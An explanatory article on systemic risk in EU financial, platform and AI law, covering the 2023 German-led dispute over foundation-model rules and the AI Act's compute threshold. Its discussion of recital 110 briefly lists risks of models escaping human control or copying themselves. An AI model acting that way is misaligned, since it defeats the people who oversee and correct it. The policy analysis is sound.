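# Systemic risk from frontier AI in German and European law and politics

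## What systemic risk means, and how it differs from harm to individuals

Systemic risk is the possibility that a failure disrupts an entire system, such as a banking sector, an election or a labour market, rather than harming only the person or firm where it began. The European Union has used the term in financial law since 2010, in law on large online platforms since 2022 and in the AI Act since 2024. The AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose AI models as models "with systemic risk" and gives companies that place them on the European market extra duties to examine and reduce the dangers. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Policymakers often call the most capable models at a given time "frontier AI".

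The AI Act applies in Germany, but German politicians often speak instead of *gesellschaftliche Risiken* (societal risks) or the risks of powerful AI systems. They may mean any harm to groups or institutions, however capable the AI involved. The Act has no such category. A cheap image generator used to spread many fakes during a local election poses a societal risk in this loose sense, but it probably does not pose a systemic risk under the Act, which ties that term to the most advanced models.

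### Finance: contagion and common exposure

Economists began studying systemic risk after the bank runs of the Great Depression. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) dates the formal treatment of the subject to the 1980s and 1990s. One of the most cited definitions, by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts.

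Contagion can cause this kind of breakdown. When a bank cannot pay its debts, the banks that lent to it lose money, and one of them may then fail to pay its own creditors. Depositors at other banks, who cannot tell a sound bank from an unsound one, withdraw their money from both. Banks short of cash sell assets in a hurry, which lowers the price of the same assets held by everyone else.

Common exposure can cause losses at many banks without a chain linking one to the next. Ten banks that have never lent each other money may all hold the same mortgage securities. If the price of those securities collapses, all ten lose money on the same day. A supervisor checking the banks' links to each other would not have found this risk.

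After the 2008 financial crisis, the de Larosière expert report of 2009 recommended a European council for systemic risk (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards 2025, in an earlier draft of the same paper). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) then created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), based in Frankfurt and chaired by the president of the European Central Bank. Article 2(c) defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the real economy and for the internal market. A 2019 amendment clarified that this can mean the real economy of a single member state. Under the same article, any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure can be systemically important to some degree, so it does not have to be large.

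If a bank fails and wipes out its shareholders, their loss may be ruinous, but the failure meets the definition of systemic risk only if the damage can reach the wider economy. The ESRB, a public body, identifies and ranks such risks, issues warnings and recommendations, and checks how they were followed up. It can publish a warning if two thirds of the votes on its General Board are in favour. Supervisors of individual banks have a different job, and before 2008 they could do it tolerably well while the risk to the whole financial system kept growing.

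### Platforms: the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the Digital Services Act (DSA), applied the term "systemic risk" to online services. Article 33 covers only platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population, and that the European Commission has designated.

Under Article 34 the companies behind these services must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, the functioning or the use of their service. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk:

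- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them human dignity, privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

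Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks found, and to consider how those measures affect freedom of expression. An outside auditor examines the company every year. The company sends its assessments to the Commission and to a national regulator and later publishes them. Fines for breaches of the DSA can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts the total fined by the end of August 2026 at 870 million euros.

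The DSA lists systemic risks but does not define the term. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* offers a workable reading, in which a single illegal post is a matter of moderation, and the systemic question is whether the recommender system, the advertising auction and the interface together spread such posts at scale. This fits the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, which stress rapid and wide dissemination.

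There is still little practical experience with assessing systemic risk. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, reviewed a year of published assessments from 23 platforms and 2 search engines. It counts risks to minors, from grooming to addictive design, among the most prominent, and says generative AI can make them worse, for instance through sexual deepfakes. But for the second year running, the Board declined to call any company's countermeasures good or best practice. The advocacy groups Liberties and EPD are more critical. In *From First to Second Iteration*, a study of what platforms reported on elections and civic discourse, they find that platforms consolidated their approach when they should have learned from experience, and warn that enforcement may reward compliance paperwork over redesign. Both groups have an interest in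 stricter rules, but the Board's reluctance to single out a measure that works does not contradict their criticism.

### Where the two kinds of harm part

Hacker and colleagues treat a harm as individual when it affects only one person or a few. They look for four features of a systemic harm: large scale, damage to a group or institution beyond the sum of the personal injuries, effects that may be irreversible, and connections so complex that nobody can fully predict how a failure will spread. These features are useful, but they describe the damage once it exists, and law also has to deal with causes and responsibilities.

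Individual harm usually has a local origin, as when a medical program misreads one patient's scan or a lender's clerk enters the wrong income. Systemic harm tends to originate in something that many people depend on at once, such as a payment system, a recommender algorithm, or a model inside hundreds of products. It may also result from decisions that are each defensible, as each of the ten banks in the example above may have had sound reasons to buy the securities.

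A failure can harm one person or many. A misread scan injures one patient, and the next patient's scan is a separate case. A defect in a shared component reaches everyone who relies on it, either by contagion or because each of them has a copy. When each has a copy, the failures are correlated, so if one user meets the fault, others probably will too. Ordinary precautions assume that failures are independent. An insurer can cover house fires because houses rarely burn together, and a person turned away by one bank can try another because each bank makes its own judgment.

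The gravity of a harm does not depend on whether it has an identifiable victim. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This seriously harmed an identifiable person, but Hacker and colleagues would not call it systemic if such cases remain exceptional. If AI-generated falsehoods gradually erode public trust in sources of information, the harm may be greater, but no individual can show what share of it they suffered, as a claim for compensation normally requires.

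The people who can prevent harm to individuals are also not the ones who can prevent systemic risk. A hospital can test its program, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. But when a whole system is at risk, people who protect themselves can add to the danger, as savers do when they prudently withdraw their money during a bank run. Someone who can see the whole system or who controls the shared component has to act, and they may have little reason to do so unless the law obliges them.

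Systemic harm and harm to individuals overlap. In a financial crisis, for example, many people lose their jobs and savings. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, notes that "systemic" is ambiguous, since a risk may be systemic because it comes from a technical system or because it threatens a system in society. Palumbo accepts both senses but gives more weight to the second, arguing that origin alone would not have justified a new legal category, since any risk from a large platform already has to be traced through that platform.

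The law took the term "systemic risk" from finance, where such risk is easier to measure. Banks have balance sheets, and an economist can say with some precision which institutions make up the financial system and who owes what to whom. Nobody has a comparable account of civic discourse. As Palumbo observes, no unified theory explains how digital services endanger society as an interconnected system, so it is unsettled when a threat to many people's individual rights becomes a systemic one.

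### Ten employers and one model

Correlated errors make it more likely that every employer rejects the same suitable applicant. For example, a suitable applicant might apply to ten employers, each with a hiring tool that wrongly rejects the applicant with probability 0.2. If the employers use different tools that err independently, the probability that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰ = 0.0000001024, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it errs identically everywhere, there is in effect only one decision, so the probability of ten rejections is 0.2.

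In both arrangements, a suitable applicant can expect 10 × 0.2 = 2 wrong rejections, so a million such applicants will receive about two million. With independent tools, these fall on some 893,000 people, who receive a little over two each on average, and the expected number of people shut out by every employer is 0.1. With the shared model, most applicants are better off because 800,000 receive no wrong rejections, but all ten employers wrongly reject the other 200,000.

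The risk of exclusion by all ten employers can be substantial even if they do not all use the same model. If they use *k* different models that err independently, the probability of exclusion is 0.2 to the power *k*, which is 4 per cent with two models, 0.8 per cent with three and about 0.03 per cent with five. Different brand names do not guarantee different models. Suppose that ten tools behave as one in a tenth of all cases, for example because their makers started from the same base model, and err independently in the rest. The probability of ten rejections is then roughly 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one applicant in fifty, which is nearly 200,000 times the probability under full independence.

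The usual checks do not reveal this pattern. An employer that audits its own tool finds an error rate of 20 per cent in every scenario. An applicant rejected by ten firms, each of which was entitled to turn people down, cannot see that the rejections have a common cause. To find the pattern, someone must compare decisions across employers. Removing it requires correcting the model or having employers use different ones.

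The numbers are invented, and identical error is the extreme case. Real employers set their own criteria, feed in their own data and let recruiters overrule the software, which makes their errors less correlated. But Hacker and colleagues take the mechanism seriously. They use the term monoculture for a leading language model passing on a systematic bias to hiring, lending and content moderation. They also describe a variant closer to the common exposure of banks, in which institutions use separate models that resemble each other because their developers trained them on similar data. If the 200,000 excluded applicants shared an ethnic origin or a disability, the result would be what Hacker and colleagues call discrimination at scale. They regard bias as systemic when it affects substantial parts of a protected group, but not when it appears in a single output, and they add that a later update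 to the model cannot undo the years of exclusion.

### Models, systems and the Act's ordinary risk tiers

The AI Act has specific terms for the products and companies in this example. The *model* is the trained mathematical object, which by itself has no interface and no particular purpose. A *system* is the product built on it, here the hiring tool. The *provider* is the company that develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A *downstream provider*, such as the vendor of the hiring tool, builds a system on a model that usually comes from another company. The employer, which only uses the tool, is a *deployer*. The *AI Office*, a part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems.

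Apart from its rules on models, the Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. It prohibits a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, including recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for them once those duties apply. Transparency rules require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry few or no specific duties under the Act.

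The tiers depend on what a system is for. A hiring tool is high-risk even if the model inside it is small and old. Systemic risk is a property of the model, so a frontier model keeps that classification however it is used. The two sets of rules can therefore apply together, separately or not at all, and they leave a gap between them. A provider examines a high-risk system for its own errors, so the ten employers' tools could each pass with an error rate that the authorities accept and still all reject the same applicants.

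### How the DSA and the AI Act compare

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk. In brief, Article 3(65) covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the value chain. The Act starts mainly from capability, rather than from reach as the DSA does, so, as Palumbo notes, a model can count as systemically risky while its provider still has few customers. Hacker and colleagues describe risk as spreading horizontally under the DSA, from user to user, and vertically under the AI Act, from a model into the products that others build on it.

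They think the DSA handles systemic risk better than the AI Act. A platform stays under the DSA's duties as long as it has at least 45 million users, but a model may drop out of the AI Act's systemic-risk category because a competitor has released a better one, even though the first model is as widely used and dangerous as before. They also object that the AI Act requires a significant impact on the Union market, a test that suits financial risk but is poorly suited to harm to democratic debate or the environment.

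Hacker and colleagues' best example is hallucination, the production of false statements by language models. They cite a study that found a rate of 40 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for its successor GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the argument depends only on the direction. If better models hallucinate less, the risk is hardly specific to the best ones and is difficult to fit under the AI Act's definition. The DSA covers it as soon as a designated platform or search engine builds in such a model. They are less convincing on discrimination, which the DSA expressly names. They argue that it also falls under the AI Act's definition, but concede that the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. They rely instead on people using advanced models more widely and trusting them more. That is largely an argument about reach, while the definition requires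 a risk specific to capabilities.

Palumbo sees the AI Act and the DSA as closer together. Both rest on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, so the AI Act's reference to the Union market may exclude little in practice. Its list of protected interests ends with "society as a whole", which makes it nearly as open as the DSA's. Recital 118 of the AI Act supports this reading. If a model is part of a designated platform or search engine, complying with the DSA is presumed to satisfy the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption holds only if companies examine how the model and the platform reinforce each other, which separate assessments would miss.

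On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the very large search engines that it supervises under the DSA. It had never before designated an AI chatbot (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The service qualifies because it can search the web, and its search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), who had argued for such a step three years earlier, expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These come on top of its duties under the AI Act, and the two sets do not correspond exactly, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

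The DSA and the AI Act require companies to identify systemic risks themselves, under the Commission's supervision, whereas in finance a public board does this. The companies must also weigh contested values such as public security and civic discourse against their users' rights. Palumbo finds this troubling and describes it as a quasi-regulatory power, of a kind new to EU law, held by firms with a commercial interest in the outcome. The obvious counterargument is that the companies know their products best.

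Neither law is certain to help the applicant who was rejected ten times. A hiring tool is not a platform with 45 million users. If the shared model is old and modest, its provider would probably have no systemic-risk duties under the AI Act either, however many employers rely on it.

### What the Bundestag can do

The AI Act is an EU regulation that applies directly, and the German parliament cannot change it. Parliament passes the national law that determines who enforces the Act in Germany, and it can press the federal government, which votes on EU legislation. In a motion (*Antrag*), a parliamentary group asks parliament to adopt a position or to call on the government to act. A motion makes no law even if it passes, and opposition motions usually fail. In a minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*), a group submits written questions that the government must answer in writing. There is no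 vote, but the answer puts the government's view on record and sometimes includes previously unpublished figures. A current-affairs debate (*Aktuelle Stunde*) consists of short speeches on a topical matter and ends without a decision.

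## The 2023 dispute over binding rules for foundation models

In 2023, the German federal government joined France and Italy in trying to keep binding duties for developers of the most capable AI models out of the EU's AI Act. If they had succeeded, the Act would probably have no category of models "with systemic risk". Negotiators at the time mostly used the term *foundation models* for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

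### Three drafts of one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The vendor of a hiring tool would have had to manage the tool's risks, but the company that trained the underlying model would have had no duties merely for training it. That made sense while most AI products served a single purpose.

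The Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed on its version of the AI Act in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the details in later legal acts. The European Parliament went much further, voting on 14 June 2023, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, to impose specific duties on every provider of a foundation model. Before releasing a model, the provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts. It would also have to check its training data, test the model's performance and security, write documentation for companies building on the model and register it in an EU database. Providers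 of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from an AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Three weeks before that vote, on 24 May, the Bundestag's digital committee had questioned eight experts and two senior officials about generative AI. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), Rasmus Rothe, chairman of the German AI industry association, complained that three drafts had taken three completely different views of generative AI, and said nobody could know what the technology would do in 6, 12 or 18 months. He wanted to take this part of the law out of the slow legislative process and rely on self-certification, private testing bodies and expert review.

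Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, started from the same uncertainty but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She argued that nobody can list a foundation model's risks in advance, because it has no fixed purpose and its users behave unpredictably. She therefore wanted the law to require continuous monitoring, above all after release, and named the DSA's rules on systemic risks as a possible template. She did not want companies alone to decide which risks were foreseeable, and asked for independent audits and access for researchers. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the committee, asked whether the AI Act should also borrow the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. Helberger saw good reasons to treat very large providers differently, provided that smaller ones did not escape all responsibility.

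Negotiators took up a similar idea in the autumn. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed tiered duties. All foundation models would face basic transparency rules, and very capable ones would also need outside testing and measures against their risks. General-purpose systems used on a large scale would face further duties, and one criterion under discussion was 45 million registered users. By late October the tiered approach seemed to have broad support.

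### The German, French and Italian paper

The agreement broke down on 10 November, when German, French and Italian officials spoke out against any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives left the meeting early. The three countries needed only one more state to block the text in the Council. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, and blocking a text takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the Union's population. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 per cent between them.

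A few days later the three governments set out their position in a joint paper. They argued that the AI Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such, because the risks lie in the use. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for model developers through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities, limits and testing. A public body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU might introduce them later, but only if developers repeatedly broke the code, and after studying the violations and their effects.

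"Mandatory" therefore meant only that a developer would have had to commit to a code. The developer could have broken the code without paying a fine.

### The case for regulating only applications

Jonas Andrulis, the founder and chief executive of the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, had already made much of this argument to the Bundestag committee in May. He said the draft sometimes read as if every computer manufacturer had to answer for the nasty letters people write on a computer. His company built foundation models for some of Europe's largest firms, and he said it could neither foresee nor control how those firms used them. Rothe added that he had used a model to write a birthday card the weekend before, and somebody else could use the same model to spread false news before an election.

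The other argument was about cost. A company has to pay for lawyers, documentation and tests however many customers it has, so the expense weighs more heavily on a small developer. Andrulis pointed out that Europe had no Microsoft or Google, only smaller companies whose best people would spend their time on compliance. Philipp Hacker, who later co-wrote *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warned the committee that the rules might tailor the market to a duopoly of Google and Microsoft. In November 2023 Germany and France each had an AI company at stake. Germany's Aleph Alpha had just announced an investment round of about 500 million dollars, and the Paris start-up Mistral, only months old, had released its first model in September.

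The concern about small firms is plausible, but the hearing produced little evidence for it. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP asked how much it would cost a company to comply with the Act, and Rothe replied that nobody knew yet because the requirements kept changing. Hacker mentioned that Google's chatbot Bard was available in 180 countries but not in the EU. Google launched it there in July, after talks with the Irish data protection authority, so existing privacy law explains the delay better than an AI Act that was not yet in force.

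The argument from size is also much stronger against the text Parliament adopted in June than against the October tiers. Parliament wanted to impose the full set of duties on every foundation model. The tiers would probably have left Aleph Alpha and Mistral, as they were then, with the lighter duties and put most of the burden on the American companies whose dominance the three governments feared.

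### Why downstream firms cannot repair a model

A law that regulates only applications has to rely on the companies that build them. Such a company usually accesses the model through an interface. It can write instructions for the model, filter its answers, restrict what users may ask and refuse to offer it for sensitive purposes. It generally cannot inspect the training data, and it cannot retrain the original model. When it finds a fault, it can work around it in its own product, but every other company building on the model has to find and work around the same fault.

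Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, told the Bundestag committee that as the world comes to rely on fewer and larger models, damage in one can spread into countless downstream applications. She also rejected the objection that some of the requirements were technically impossible, arguing that if nobody could build a car with brakes, people would give up the car rather than the brakes.

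Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, compared a foundation model to clay that one person supplies, another makes into a vase or an ashtray, and a third buys. If the clay is poisonous, the vase will be too. In the same way, she argued, bias, poor explainability and data protection problems arise in the model and pass into the products built on it. She argued that the supplier, potter and buyer should each be responsible for the decisions they control, so the developer should not carry the whole burden. A potter who knows from the documentation what is wrong with the clay can add safeguards or choose not to make tableware, and a buyer can misuse even a good vase.

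Andrulis was right that a developer cannot foresee every use, but Wachter's division of duties does not depend on such foresight, because it requires the developer to look for faults that will be present whatever the use. The comparison with a computer used to type a nasty letter fits these faults poorly, since the malice comes from the writer, while a model that invents facts will do so for an honest user too. The three governments had a stronger point about hazards that depend on context, such as whether a chatbot is suitable for children, because the company building the product knows more about it than the model's developer does.

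Several experts stood between the camps. Hacker wanted binding minimum standards for all models, for instance on training data and content moderation, but as an exception. He thought most duties, including risk management, should apply to high-risk applications, because nobody can work through a million possible uses beforehand. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, largely agreed with him and wanted to do little at the model level, "but also a little". Hacker also wanted every company in the chain to have a right to information from the others, since none of them has everything it needs to comply. Andrulis, too, complained that American providers no longer disclosed even the size of their models and that his customers needed transparency to take responsibility. The experts thus agreed more on passing information down the chain than on anything else,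 and the paper's model cards were a weak version of this.

### The Bundestag committees in November

The digital committee returned to the subject on 15 November, five days after the breakdown in Brussels and before the joint paper became public. It first heard the government's account of Britain's AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Daniela Kluckert, parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, said that the British government had wanted international coordination on especially grave risks, "the so-called Frontier AI Risk". Germany supported the final declaration, which dealt with identifying and containing the risks of particularly capable AI systems. The summit also set up an expert panel under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for which Germany had nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research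 Center for Artificial Intelligence.

The government had some reservations about this focus. Benjamin Brake, a senior official in the digital ministry, reported that Germany had pressed for a discussion of AI's opportunities and had obtained a session on them, where it stressed health care. He conceded that the summit had still been mainly about risks, some possibly far in the future. Parsa Marvi of the SPD, the largest governing party, cited civil society groups that thought the declaration neglected the harm AI was already doing. Anna Christmann, a Green politician and the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, answered that it was right to look at frontier AI because more was still to come, but that governments also had to watch the effects of current models. When Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked whether Germany planned an AI safety institute like the British and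 American ones, Kluckert said that nothing of the kind was planned. Germany later set one up, and it began work in August 2026.

Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, said of the AI Act that 73 per cent of large models came from the United States, 15 per cent from China and very few from Europe, and that it made more sense to ask how Europe could get more models than how best to regulate the few it had. Citing press reports that Germany and France were resisting stricter rules, he asked what the government had in mind. Christmann described a milder position than the one the joint paper would later take. Germany wanted to separate the development of models from their application, with transparency rules for development and the core of the Act covering applications.

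Joana Cotar, who belonged to no parliamentary group, asked whether there was any truth in an accusation by Bengio, whose panel the government was about to support. He had accused Germany, France and other states of trying to torpedo the rules for general-purpose AI to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that the government wanted to conclude the negotiations quickly and secure the best conditions for companies developing models in Europe, which explained its motive more than it refuted the accusation.

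FDP member Maximilian Mordhorst asked whether the summit had influenced the negotiations on the Act. Christmann thought the negotiations had instead influenced the summit, since Europe had shown other countries that they needed such a debate. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked whether the government, having endorsed the declaration's account of the risks, still opposed outside safety tests for high-risk systems before they reached the market. Christmann said it did, because self-assessment was a basic principle of the Act. The Bundestag record shows that the government discussed the dangers of the most capable models at an international summit while opposing anything beyond transparency duties for their developers at home. The two positions are compatible if the danger lies in the application, as stated in the joint paper, but the summit's declaration had attributed much of the danger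 to the models' capabilities.

The committee then recommended that the Bundestag reject a CDU/CSU motion on Germany's negotiating position. The CDU/CSU voted for the motion, the SPD, the Greens, the FDP and the Left voted against it, and the AfD abstained. The vote had little to do with foundation models, since the CDU/CSU and the government largely agreed on keeping the rules for model developers light. Rößner objected that the motion called for uniform enforcement without an authority at EU level and ignored biometric mass surveillance. Domscheit-Berg objected that it would take software for job advertisements out of the high-risk class, and Mordhorst said it neglected civil rights.

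Two weeks later, on 29 November, the research committee discussed the joint paper itself, as the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023) records. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU spoke of a fierce battle in Brussels and said that Germany should become world champion in research and jobs, not in regulation. Christmann, now speaking as a member of parliament, called Germany's common voice with France and Italy an important success. She summed up the position as regulating applications by risk "but not the development of models", and this time did not mention transparency rules for developers.

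Mario Brandenburg, parliamentary state secretary in the research ministry, said that his ministry fully agreed with the paper and considered it neither sensible nor useful to regulate base models. He was also sceptical of any threshold based on a model's size, telling the committee that a megabyte had once been a lot of data and that legislation is slow. He preferred a practical decision to a fast one, whereas Christmann had told the digital committee that finishing quickly was the priority. Brandenburg's ministry did not lead the negotiations, but his remarks show that the government had not settled how much delay it would accept. His objection to size thresholds was good and did not depend on his view that models should have no binding rules.

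### The compromise of December 2023

The Commission had meanwhile tried to save the tiers. On 19 November it circulated a draft with two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. The upper level covered models with systemic risks, whose providers could follow codes of practice. Helberger had borrowed the term "systemic risks" from the DSA in May as a template for monitoring, and the draft now used it to define a category of models. The draft also offered the three governments something close to their codes of conduct, but backed by law.

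Late on 8 December, after three days of talks, Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement that largely followed this structure. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power, a test similar to the size test that Brandenburg had criticised.

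Parliament obtained what it had cared about most, which was binding duties for model developers, with fines for violations and supervision by the new AI Office. It gave up requiring a full risk assessment for every foundation model, so the broad list of risks in its June text, including those to the environment and the rule of law, no longer applied to ordinary models.

Germany, France and Italy did not get a law confined to applications or a code without sanctions. But the heavier duties fell on only a few models, most of them American, and providers of open-source models without systemic risk were exempt from much of the documentation. The industry also helped work out the details through the Code of Practice. The governments got something like the period without penalties they had wanted, since the final Act applied the duties for new models from August 2025 but the fines for their providers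 only from August 2026.

For some weeks it was unclear whether Germany would accept the result. When the parties in a German coalition disagree on an EU law, the government usually abstains, which has the same effect as voting no in a qualified-majority vote. Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, was among the last to agree. At the end of January 2024 the government announced it would vote in favour, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

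## How the AI Act defines and identifies models with systemic risk

The AI Act, which the ambassadors approved in February 2024, entered into force on 1 August of that year. It defines systemic risk in terms of harm to society, but it identifies models with systemic risk mainly by their capabilities, and in practice by how much computation was used to train them. Much of the criticism of this part of the Act concerns that mismatch.

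### The definition in Article 3(65)

*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines systemic risk at point 65 by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because the models harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer through the companies that build on it to the people who use their products.

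Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition sets no fixed level, a company must compare its model with the best ones at the time. Carey (2025) calls the definition recursive in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal critique of this part of the Act.

Lawyers can read "specific to" in two ways. On a narrow reading, a risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it. Step-by-step help with making a pathogen would qualify if weaker models could not give it, but phishing emails would not, because weaker models write them well enough. On a broader reading, the risk only has to arise from the advanced capabilities, even if weaker models pose a milder version of it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025)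 refer to risks specific to the most advanced models, which is closer to the narrow reading and does not resolve the difficulty with hallucination that Hacker and colleagues raised. The guidelines bind neither providers nor courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The condition about the market can be met in two ways. The first is reach, but wide use alone is not enough. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a popular model that could not harm anyone would pose no risk. The second alternative includes foreseeable effects, so the Commission does not have to wait for damage.

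The value-chain condition excludes a fault confined to a single product. It is also hard to apply to models that a company keeps to itself. According to the European Commission, a model used only internally still counts as placed on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. But Article 2(8), as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a laboratory's most capable model may remain largely outside the Act for months.

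### The examples in recital 110

Recital 110 illustrates the definition with examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. It also lists dangers that international bodies had already identified: models may lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help attackers find and exploit software vulnerabilities, escape human control, or copy themselves. The same list includes harmful bias and discrimination with risks to "individuals, communities or societies", and harm to privacy.

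The list does not separate systemic harm from harm to individuals, and the recital does not specify how many people bias must affect to be systemic. The most natural way to reconcile the recital with Article 3(65) is to count bias as a systemic risk only when a model carries it into many products at once, as in the case of the ten employers. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the mention of individuals does not make one discriminatory rejection a systemic risk.

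The weapons examples have the opposite problem. Help with a biological weapon may well be specific to advanced capabilities, but one attacker using one product would be enough to cause a disaster, and only the capability itself would have to spread along the value chain. Bias spreads easily along the chain but isn't specific to advanced capabilities, since small and old models are biased too. Hardly any example in the recital clearly satisfies every part of the definition. The Code of Practice avoids some of this difficulty by naming four risks that its signatories must always examine.

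### Article 51: capability or a Commission decision

Under the Act, a model can fall into the systemic-risk category without proof of a particular danger. According to Recital 111, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present them.

To be classified as having systemic risk, a model must first be general-purpose. As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Where this test gives the wrong result, the classification depends on the model's actual range of abilities. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose,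 because it does only one thing.

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which should be assessed with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models.

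This number is the total number of operations performed in all of training. Carey describes it as operations per second, but that is a measure of chip speed. A small cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a large one running for a month.

### Estimating the computation

For ordinary large language models the European Commission gives a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts) and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

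According to figures Meta published in 2024, its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By this formula, its training took 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, almost four times the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters, since the amount of training text is almost the same.

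The formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The guidelines' more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations performed in each, suggests counting only the active parameters. On that count, a model with 49 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations after 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) tokens, or about 34 trillion. If its developer mistakenly used the total number of parameters, and that total were ten times as high, the developer would calculate that the model reached the threshold after only 3.4 trillion tokens.

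A provider can also calculate training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines give the example of a small model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. On the same assumptions, 10,000 such chips would reach the threshold in a little over 23 days.

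Under recital 111, the total training computation covers everything intended to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the guidelines count the computation used to generate all 100. They exclude computation used for safety tests, for failed experiments that added only to the staff's knowledge, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can download.

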